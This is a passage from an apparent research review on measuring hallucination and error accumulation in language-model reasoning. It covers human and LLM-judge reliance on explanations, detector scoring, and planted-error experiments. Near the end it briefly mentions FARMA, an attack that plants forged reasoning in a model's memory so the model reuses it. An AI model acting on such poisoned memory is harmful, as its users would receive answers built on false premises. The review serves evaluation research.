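The other 179 people saw nine kinds of explanation, which combined three levels of stated certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure") with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and the stated certainty, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers that sounded certain, but also in answers with longer explanations. The Bayes factor comparing long with short explanations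 was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it didn't. It doesn't measure how large the effect was.

The long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, but the extra reasons didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, so they didn't justify greater confidence. People's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

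Stated certainty can help if it is accurate. In a simulation using ratings they had already collected, Steyvers and colleagues kept only those in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. People's estimates of whether the model was right became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because they could tell the model was probably wrong without knowing the right answer.

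In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people gave fluent hallucinations an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). This doesn't prove people can't tell the two apart, but any ability they had was too weak for the experiment to detect.

### Whether a trace helps people find errors

A reasoning trace gives readers something to check, so it might do better than an ordinary explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Their participants had finished secondary school but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

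| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, right or wrong. The table supports this for one-sided arguments but not for traces. Traces helped people, who accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, though they still accepted over half of the wrong answers. People accepted the smallest share of wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so that improvement amounts to about seven judgements.

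More worryingly, when participants found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They most often called the one-sided arguments helpful, but a different model had written those after R1 gave its answer. The arguments couldn't have been records of R1's reasoning, so participants' sense of having understood that reasoning was poor evidence of process faithfulness.

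Explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People answered 72.5% of questions correctly when they saw a model's prediction and explanation, and 48.5% when they saw only the prediction, while the model alone scored 60%. With explanations, people also recovered from 47.5% of the model's wrong predictions, more than with any other kind of support. One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains the material needed to check an argument, while an entrance-exam physics problem requires knowledge that Palod and colleagues' participants didn't have.

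Seeing an AI's reasoning can also make people set aside their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a relevant fact they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The length of the reasoning made little difference here, unlike in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. But the two studies measured different things, and a longer explanation may raise someone's confidence from 70% to 80% without changing their decision.

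Readers treat contradictions as a warning. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies and cited sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. When drift is internally consistent, readers therefore lose one of the few clues that help them rely less on wrong answers.

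The format of a trace also affects how well people find errors, and their preferences are a poor guide to which format to use. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in some traces and showed 50 people six formats. With a plain step-by-step trace, people located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound traces. With the most popular format, which presents a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound traces. Each person judged only one trace in each format, so the false-alarm rates probably represent two people and five people. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap in locating errors, though the formats also differed in length and detail. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*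 (2025), 125 people detected 73.5% of errors in standard traces and between 80.6% and 85.6% in three interactive formats.

These detection rates are far higher than the other studies' error rates might suggest, perhaps because the participants were looking for a mistake in a particular step. An evaluator should therefore ask annotators to find faults rather than say whether they trust the answer.

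### How reasoning changes a model judge's verdict

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed judges the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The answers came from Qwen3-8B and responded to 500 factual questions that people had typed into Google. Only 23.2% were right. Tu and colleagues report the judges' mistakes as shares of all the answers. Dividing by the number of wrong or right answers instead gives:

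| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without reasoning | With reasoning | Right answers rejected, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept most of the wrong answers. Qwen3-8B had also produced those answers, so it may have been repeating its own mistakes, but Llama3-8B's acceptance rate also rose, from 77% to 92%. Claude became much stricter, and its overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

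That gain depends on how few answers were right. If half had been right and Claude had kept the same error rates on right and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%, because it rejected so many right answers after seeing the reasoning. A judge's accuracy depends partly on whether its tendency to accept or reject answers suits the share of right answers in the test.

Stronger judges could also be misled. When the reasoning came from the larger DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning with true but irrelevant statements, and nearly all the judges rejected more answers. They attribute this to fluency, though a judge might also reasonably penalise the irrelevance itself.

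A brief explanation can change a judge's verdict. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges that handle both images and text assessed wrong answers. Adding a plain explanation reduced the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and adding step-by-step reasoning reduced it by 13.8. An explanation written to persuade had no greater effect, at 12.5 points. Judges accepted 36 to 39% of the answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. They accepted only 10% when the added text did not support the answer, so most of the shift came from the content of the explanation rather than the presence of more text.

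### Length and style with the error held fixed

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers, one sound and one with a planted error. Each pair had a plain version, a polished version and a padded version in which the wrong answer was about twice as long. To pass the length test, a judge had to choose the sound answer in both the plain and the padded version.

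On the full set of 2,092 pairs, most judges scored above 90% on most of the tests. On 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, the best and worst judges were 74 percentage points apart on the length test. Choosing pairs that had already caused mistakes makes such gaps larger. Requiring both verdicts to be correct also counts ordinary mistakes as sensitivity to length. A judge that chose correctly 80% of the time regardless of length, with independent mistakes, would pass only 64% of the pairs. To measure the effect of padding, an evaluator should compare accuracy on the plain and padded pairs.

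Some otherwise good judges had trouble with omissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on the 245 difficult pairs, at 89.7%, but scored only 59.2% when the flawed answer left out a necessary qualification. People have similar trouble; in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers of reasoning traces found omissions the hardest errors to detect. An omission may leave no false sentence or awkward transition for a reader to notice.

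Scores can correlate with style without being caused by it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two versions of a judge that gave different scores to the same texts. Length and style were the best observable predictors of where the scores differed. But shortening 24 of the texts changed the difference between the judges by only 0.02 standard deviations, and separately removing their hedging and rhetoric changed it by only 0.04. Both versions might still favour long or rhetorical text, since the experiment measured only the gap between their scores.

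Wording can also sway the smaller specialised programs used in place of a prompted judge. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), sentences with no content, such as "the document discusses", can raise the scores that AlignScore and MiniCheck give for factual support. Prompted language models are less affected.

### Errors that the judge shares

A judge with no outside evidence must rely on what it has already learned. If it has learned the same falsehood as the model under test, it will accept that falsehood even when it is clumsily worded. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this effect by using models' own answers to grade other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

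Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and accepts an answer only if it matches its own:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 95 |
| Right answers that match the judge's | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 15 | 2 |
| Answers the judge accepts | 70 | 79 |

The judge reduces a real gap of 35 points to 9. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that comparing several judges can't reveal a consistent error they all share. Comparing repeated answers has the same weakness.

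### How researchers score hallucination detectors

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need to know which answers are actually wrong. Many use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer:

F₁ = 2L / (m + n)

Here *m* and *n* are the word counts of the two answers, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

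Suppose the reference answer is "three hours". The response "The journey to the coast takes three hours if you catch the direct train" has 14 words and scores 2 × 2 / (14 + 2) = 0.25, so it counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "two hours" shares one of its two words with the reference and scores 0.5, so it counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) compared ROUGE's labels with those from a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which assessed whether two answers had the same meaning. People also checked 200 answers and confirmed 74% of the errors reported by the judge, but only 40% of those reported by ROUGE. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE is probably more reliable on ordinary answers.

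Changing the labels sharply reduced some detectors' measured performance. These are the AUCs for answers by a Mistral model to one set of factual questions:

| Detector | With ROUGE labels | With model-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, based on token probabilities | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore, based on internal activations | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Janiak and colleagues report that the score for perplexity fell by 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31.5%. The fall also depended on the model. For a Llama model, the average AUC over three sets of questions rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy.

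Length explains part of the problem. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and ROUGE gives long answers low scores even when they are right. A detector that responds to length can therefore do well against ROUGE labels without detecting errors. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in each answer four times, leaving the facts unchanged, the measured AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length remained useful for detecting errors even with the better labels. With example answers in the prompt, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral. Variation in length between repeated answers gave 0.751 for Llama, and average length gave 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy scored only about 0.02 higher in each case. Length may really be associated with errors in these datasets, but training a model to write short answers would break that association without making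 the model more truthful.

Other automatic measures disagree with people in different ways. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several with human labels on six collections of responses. A classifier called Critic scored 0.83 on one collection of dialogues and 0.49 on another, where random labels would score at least 0.50. GPT-4 was the most consistent, with scores from 0.66 to 0.84. Most measures correlated weakly with one another, so two papers that both report fewer hallucinations may have measured different changes.

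Agreement between measures can also be misleading. On two of the collections, two of the measures agreed on over 80% of the labels because both marked every response as a hallucination. Most of the responses were hallucinations, so these measures also appeared to agree with better ones. A different cut-off would not have matched the human labels better, because Kulkarni and colleagues had already chosen the best one for each measure.

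### Validating a test

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong. One writes clumsily and the other writes well. A judge never rejects a right answer, but it detects 90% of the errors in clumsy text and only 60% of those in polished text:

| | Clumsy model | Polished model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 200 |
| Errors the judge detects | 180 | 120 |
| Measured error rate | 18% | 12% |
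| Wrong answers among those accepted | 20 of 820 | 80 of 880 |

The polished model appears to make a third fewer errors than the clumsy one. It could get 300 answers wrong and still have the same measured error rate as the clumsy model. Rewriting the clumsy model's answers in better prose would lower its measured error rate from 18% to 12% without correcting any of them.

An evaluator can't find the judge's detection rates just by comparing the two models' answers, because the polished model's errors may also be subtler. The solution is to write four versions of each test item:

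| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Takes 3 hours. 11:30 gets in 14:30. OK for the walk. Take 11:30. | The journey takes three hours, so the 11:30 arrives at 14:30, which leaves enough time for the walk. I would take the 11:30. |
| Ungrounded | Takes 2 hours. 12:30 gets in 14:30. OK for the walk. Take 12:30. | The journey takes two hours, so the 12:30 arrives at 14:30, which leaves enough time for the walk. I would take the 12:30. |

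The judge's verdict should differ between the two versions in each column, which have matching wording but different grounding, and stay the same across each row, where the versions make the same claims in different words. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses both kinds of comparison, and it varies layout and length as well as wording when preserving meaning. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, since a judge that catches false numbers may still not notice when something is left out.

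People should then check that the rewriting changed only what was intended. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals, and three students rated each pair on whether the facts and logic were preserved. An evaluator should discard any pair that fails. Otherwise, a judge that lowers a score because the rewriting lost a fact will appear biased against the style.

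Fluent wording can also sway the people who label grounding. They should receive the evidence and a plain list of the claims, without knowing which model wrote the text, what the judge decided or whether the final answer was right. To label omissions, they also need a list of what a complete answer must contain. They need the evidence because reading the text alone may not be enough. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose long traces found them repetitive and hard to follow, and turned to web searches and their own knowledge.

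With these labels, the evaluator can calculate a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each style. Both are necessary because a judge may miss more errors in polished text for two different reasons. It may have become more lenient towards everything, or it may have become worse at telling sound text from unsound. A standard measure of the ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

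where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example:

| Text | Errors detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Polished, if the judge is only more lenient | 60% | 1% | 2.58 |
| Polished, if the judge tells them apart less well | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |

If the judge is only more lenient toward polished text and gives numerical scores, a stricter cut-off for that text may correct the bias. If d′ has fallen, no cut-off will restore the lost accuracy, and the judge needs better evidence or should be replaced.

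The evaluator should also score every item by word count alone and calculate the AUC. It should be close to 0.50 for well-matched pairs but may be much higher on ordinary model outputs. A detector that barely exceeds this baseline has not been shown to recognise errors much better than a word count does.

Finally, test items written by the evaluator may not resemble the errors that models make in use, so people should also audit a random sample of real outputs. The sample must include answers that the judge accepted, because checking only rejected answers can reveal the judge's false alarms but not the errors it missed. In the example with two models, an audit of 100 accepted answers from each would find about two wrong answers from the clumsy model and nine from the polished one. Applying those rates to all the accepted answers and adding the errors the judge caught gives an error rate of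 about 20% for both models.

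## Planting errors to find out what causes drift

An annotator who finds a false claim at step three of a failed trace knows where the reasoning first went wrong, but not whether that claim caused the wrong answer. Hard questions lead to both early errors and wrong answers, so the two would occur together even if the early errors did no harm. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

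| | Traces | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, early error | 10 | 1 |
| Easy, no early error | 90 | 9 |
| Hard, early error | 60 | 42 |
| Hard, no early error | 40 | 28 |

An early error makes no difference within either group, since 10% of answers to easy problems and 70% of answers to hard ones are wrong with or without it. But if we combine the groups, 61% of the traces with an early error end in a wrong answer, compared with 28% of the others.

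In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on models' internal activations to predict whether a reasoning trace would succeed. The probe reached an AUC of 0.79 after only the first step, though it may partly be detecting how hard the question is.

Chakrabarti (2026, *Reliability Scales Inversely*) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long factual answers, and tried to control for difficulty. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In an eight-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The rate of unsupported claims after supported ones was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one, so these ratios imply gaps of about 6 and 21 percentage points.

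The pattern remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim, which excludes subjects about which the model has no information. But difficulty also varies within an answer. A biography may move from a famous career to an obscure childhood, and false claims would cluster in the obscure part even if none of them caused another.

Chakrabarti also intervened by using a stronger model's probabilities to adjust the smaller model's choice of tokens, which removed 35 to 74% of later unsupported claims. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the two models constant, but it used the stronger model's knowledge to decide which tokens to make less likely. That knowledge could reduce errors even if earlier false claims had no effect on later ones.

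### An experiment that can show cause

To test whether an error causes failure, researchers have to insert it themselves:

1. Fix the model and its settings, and choose questions that it can answer correctly at least some of the time.
2. Cut a trace at a chosen point and add a false, true or irrelevant step, picked at random. The three should be similar in length and style.
3. Let the model continue without telling it that anything has changed.
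4. Record whether the final answer is wrong, whether later steps use the inserted one, and whether the model corrects or abandons it.

For the traveller's question, the false step could be "The journey takes two hours", the true one "The journey takes three hours" and the irrelevant one "There are three trains on the list". The last two are needed because any text the model didn't write might disturb its reasoning. Here are some invented results:

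| Inserted step | Continuations | Later steps use it | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 200 | 100 | 90 |
| True | 200 | 150 | 40 |
| Irrelevant | 200 | 10 | 50 |

The false step raises the error rate by 25 percentage points compared with the true step, and by 20 compared with the irrelevant one. The five-point gap between the true and irrelevant steps could mean that the true step helped or that the irrelevant one distracted the model. A fourth group with nothing inserted would help show which. If every continuation came from a different question, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point difference would run from about 16 to 34 points. If the continuations came from 20 questions repeated ten times each, the estimate would be much less certain.

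The effect of reusing the false step is harder to measure. Suppose 80 of the 90 wrong answers came from the 100 continuations that used it. The error rate is then 80% with reuse and 10% without it, but we can't conclude that reuse caused the 70-point difference. The researchers controlled which continuations received the false step but not which ones used it, and the model may have used it more often on hard questions.

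The model also recovered in 110 of the 200 continuations with a false step, or 55%. It answered 160 correctly after a true step, so the false step caused about 50 of the 90 wrong answers.

### Facts a model knows but misstates in context

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that one error can lead to another in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and airline routes to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" first and then gave a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, it answered no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

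Zhang and colleagues call it *hallucination snowballing* when a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes to support it. However, every claim they checked was false, so a model inclined to reject claims would have scored well without recognising the errors. Including true claims would have tested for this.

In the other experiment, the models were told to think step by step before answering, instead of answering first. They made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the route questions wrong. This suggests that committing to an answer too early caused many of the errors, although writing out the steps also gave the models more computation before they answered.

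Similarly, in their reasoning traces, the small Qwen models that Hu and colleagues tested often misstated facts that they got right when asked separately. Hu and colleagues call these errors *context-sensitive factual hallucinations* and attribute them to interference from the surrounding reasoning.

But their procedure starts from errors made in context, so it can't detect facts that the model gets right in context but wrong alone. Suppose researchers tested 1,000 facts both ways:

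| | Right alone | Wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the trace | 830 | 70 |
| Wrong in the trace | 70 | 30 |

The model gets 100 facts wrong with or without the context, so the context does no net harm, even though the bottom row alone seems to show that it explains 70% of the errors. Even if the context did increase errors, the cause could be the length of the trace, its wording or an earlier false step. To isolate the effect of the false step, researchers would have to replace it with a true one and keep the rest of the context the same.

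### Errors in a model's own history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Before testing a later turn, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. By comparing histories of the same length, they could separate the effect of past errors from the effect of a longer conversation.

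As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

This is different from carrying a wrong total forward. Suppose the correct total is 40, the history shows 50, and the next word adds 7. Sinha and colleagues count 57 as correct because the model has updated the previous total properly, so the drop in accuracy reflects new mistakes. But their rule, taken literally, would mark 47 as wrong, even though that answer corrects the error in the history. Researchers repeating the experiment should record such corrections separately.

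With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whether all the earlier answers were right or all were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models focus on solving the task instead of continuing the pattern in their context. The models also started each turn without their earlier thinking, and their new thinking didn't refer back to previous answers, which may also explain the result. Removing earlier history helped models without thinking too, which supports this second explanation. If thinking helps because the model starts afresh, it may offer less protection against an error within the current trace.

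### False steps inside a trace

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested errors of that kind. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The percentages of continuations that ended in a wrong answer were:

| Model | School maths | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
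| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, a planted error did more damage on tasks that were harder for the model. Altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school maths and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. Earlier errors also did more damage. The failure rate was 33.5% when the error was planted a quarter of the way through the trace and 22.5% when it was planted three-quarters of the way through. Harder questions may therefore make errors both more likely and more damaging.

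The rates for hard reasoning are probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations on those tasks, human annotators put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The annotators still found more failures there than on general knowledge (15%) or school maths (0%). A comparison with harmless edits at the same points would help show whether the planted errors caused the failures, because a model that barely solved a problem the first time might fail after any change to its trace.

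DeepSeek's low rates fit the possibility that reasoning training helps models recover. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that a model can recover without showing it in the trace. They planted simple mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of the reasoning. On school maths, three DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong result in the trace but gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases. These models corrected the trace in less than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% on school maths and 81.9% on a harder set.

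Models recovered far less often from their own mistakes than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues report recovery rates of at most 1.9%, calculated over all questions, including those with sound reasoning. Among the traces that reached a wrong result, between 0% and 11% led to a right final answer. Phan and colleagues infer that models rarely use their ability to detect errors unless someone has planted one. But natural errors occur mainly on questions the model finds difficult, while most errors were planted in questions it could otherwise solve. Recovery from a planted arithmetic error is therefore a poor guide to recovery from a model's own errors.

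Researchers can avoid part of this problem by reusing natural mistakes. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut traces three-quarters of the way through and had the model regenerate the ending. They compared right and wrong traces on questions where the model had produced both. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model repeated a right answer 45 to 96% of the time and a wrong answer 14 to 62%.

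In many wrong traces, the answer was therefore not yet settled by that point. But a changed answer could still be wrong, and in some traces the mistake may have come in the last quarter, which the researchers removed. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) varies the cut more gradually. It cuts wrong responses to 131 maths questions at every tenth of their length, from 10% to 90%, and generates 32 continuations from each point to measure how accuracy falls as the model continues from more of a failed trace.

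### Accepting a correction without recovering

Researchers can also plant corrections. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, using 40 failed traces about RFCs, the technical documents that describe how the internet works. They inserted a true statement before, at or after the first false one, then had a model continue from there. The model accepted 71.83% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the interventions reversed the hallucinated outcome.

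A model accepts a correction when it includes the new statement in its reasoning. To recover, it also has to fix any other errors and supply any missing facts that the correct answer depends on. In one question, a model had to say which document RFC 3866 replaced. It wrongly remembered that RFC 3866 was about email headers, when it is about language tags in directories. Accepting the right title would fix that premise, but the model would still need to know which document RFC 3866 replaced. The failed traces also averaged about seven false claims each, so correcting one often left others in place.

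We can't divide 22.5 by 71.83 to find how often accepted corrections worked, because the two figures use different groupings of the data, as Yu and colleagues point out. Even if they covered the same traces, the recovery rate after acceptance could be anywhere from 0% to 31%, since some recoveries might have followed rejected corrections. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces but a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model continued them, so some failures may be due to the smaller model's limited knowledge.

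Telling a model where its error is doesn't always lead it to the right answer either. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open-weight models solved fewer than 40% of problems even with that information. Inserting expressions of uncertainty into their reasoning did steer them away from wrong paths. Researchers should therefore measure separately whether a model notices an error, whether it changes course and whether it reaches the right answer.

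### Splitting or adding context

The way a user supplies information can cause errors even if none of it is false. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gradually explains how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many he needs and how quickly they melt.

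Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so lost information or awkward rewording explains little of the drop. Kawada's results on DRIFT-BENCH, where accuracy also fell over several turns, did not include this comparison.

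Another test shows that missing information is only part of the problem. After a split conversation, Laban and colleagues restated every piece in a final message and let the model try again. On four tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same list with no earlier conversation, so the history still lowered its score by about 14 points. They found that models often guessed missing details, proposed a solution too early and then relied on it. To measure how much those early attempts contribute to the drop, researchers could remove them from the history or replace them with requests for more information.

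The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models, whereas thinking protected Qwen3 in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The tasks may explain the difference. A model writing a program from a partial description may treat its own assumptions as the user's requirements, while adding a number to a running total involves no guessing about what the user wants.

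In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six small models over 16 rounds, starting with no extra context and adding one passage at a time. The passages were either relevant but partly flawed, or irrelevant. With relevant passages, the measured hallucination rate for Qwen2.5-7B was already 86% after one passage and reached 92% after 15. With irrelevant passages, it rose from 94% to 100%. Wei and colleagues conclude that accumulating context drives hallucination and eventually "locks" the model's attention.

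The scores give reason to doubt this. From round seven onwards, three different models have identical scores for similarity to the reference answers, to four decimal places (0.8228 with relevant context and 0.8119 with irrelevant context). Different answers should not produce identical scores. The scoring program may have read the added passages, which were the same for every model, and cut off the text before the answers. If so, part of the measured rise could come from the passages.

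The evidence for locked attention has a similar problem. Wei and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each round's attention distribution with the original, and the divergence levelled off at about 0.69. With natural logarithms, the measure can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, which it reaches when two distributions don't overlap. Adding text changes which positions receive attention, so the plateau may reflect longer prompts rather than a change in how the model reasons.

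### Counting corrections as well as errors

A longer trace gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to correct them. In one group of Lu and colleagues' failed traces, the model corrected or rejected 54% of the false claims it had introduced. Those traces also contained about twice as many moments of reflection as successful ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies hallucinations, but the difference could also arise because models reflect more on questions that are hard for them.

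Suppose that at each step a sound trace has a probability *e* of going wrong, and a trace that has gone wrong has a probability *c* of being put right. If wₜ is the share of traces that are wrong after *t* steps, then

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)wₜ + e(1 − wₜ)

When both probabilities stay constant, the share of wrong traces settles at *e*/(*e* + *c*). With *e* at 1% and no corrections, half the traces are wrong after 69 steps, and nearly all are wrong eventually. If *c* is 4%, only 19% are wrong after 69 steps, and the share never rises above 20%. Models that make new errors at the same rate can therefore end up with very different shares of wrong traces if they correct errors at different rates.

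A test of accumulation must count how often sound reasoning goes wrong, how often wrong reasoning recovers, and how many opportunities there were for each. It should also separate errors that reuse an earlier error from unrelated new ones. If *e* rises after a planted error, the model has become more likely to make new mistakes, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. If *c* falls as the trace grows, the model has become less likely to recover. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't separate these effects, because the models usually differ in training as well as in the length of their traces.

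Yu and colleagues propose starting from the same trace and varying the number of unchecked claims, the amount of checking and where the model stops. They rate the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate as limited or mixed. They identify direct evidence that models reuse errors in one setting, an attack called FARMA. The attack places forged reasoning in a model's memory, and the model later reuses it. This shows that such reuse can happen, but not how often it happens in normal use.

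Yu and colleagues suggest measuring ordinary reuse by planting supported, unsupported and refuted premises, with and without an independent check that could repair them. They list this experiment as still missing. Jia and Mu's planted errors cover part of it, but only in models with seven to nine billion parameters, and without varying whether there is an outside check. It is therefore still unclear how often an ordinary error survives checking and changes the answer of a much larger model.

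## Testing whether more reasoning brings more hallucination

The claim that reasoning makes models hallucinate more can mean at least three things. Models marketed as reasoning models may give more false answers than other models, the training that teaches a model to reason may make it hallucinate more, or a single model may hallucinate more when it thinks longer about the same question. Each of these needs its own comparison. For example, training could make a model more likely to guess, even if that model guesses less often the longer it thinks.

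### Comparing one model with another

The claim became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. It compared the two new models with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong (the "hallucination rate") | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
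| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 36% | 57% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures and are correct only if both measures are shares of all questions. In that case, o1 declined far more questions than o3. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more right and more wrong ones. But a larger share of o3's answers were also wrong, perhaps because it attempted harder questions that o1 declined. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge.

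All three are reasoning models, so the table can't show whether reasoning models hallucinate more than others. The gap between o1 and o3 was also much smaller on SimpleQA, with rates of 44% and 51%. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

Hallucination has not risen steadily in later reasoning models. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI found at least one major error in 7.3% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% from GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures can't be combined with PersonQA results into a single trend, because the GPT-5.2 test used prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT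 conversations and the Astra system card includes cases that users had flagged.

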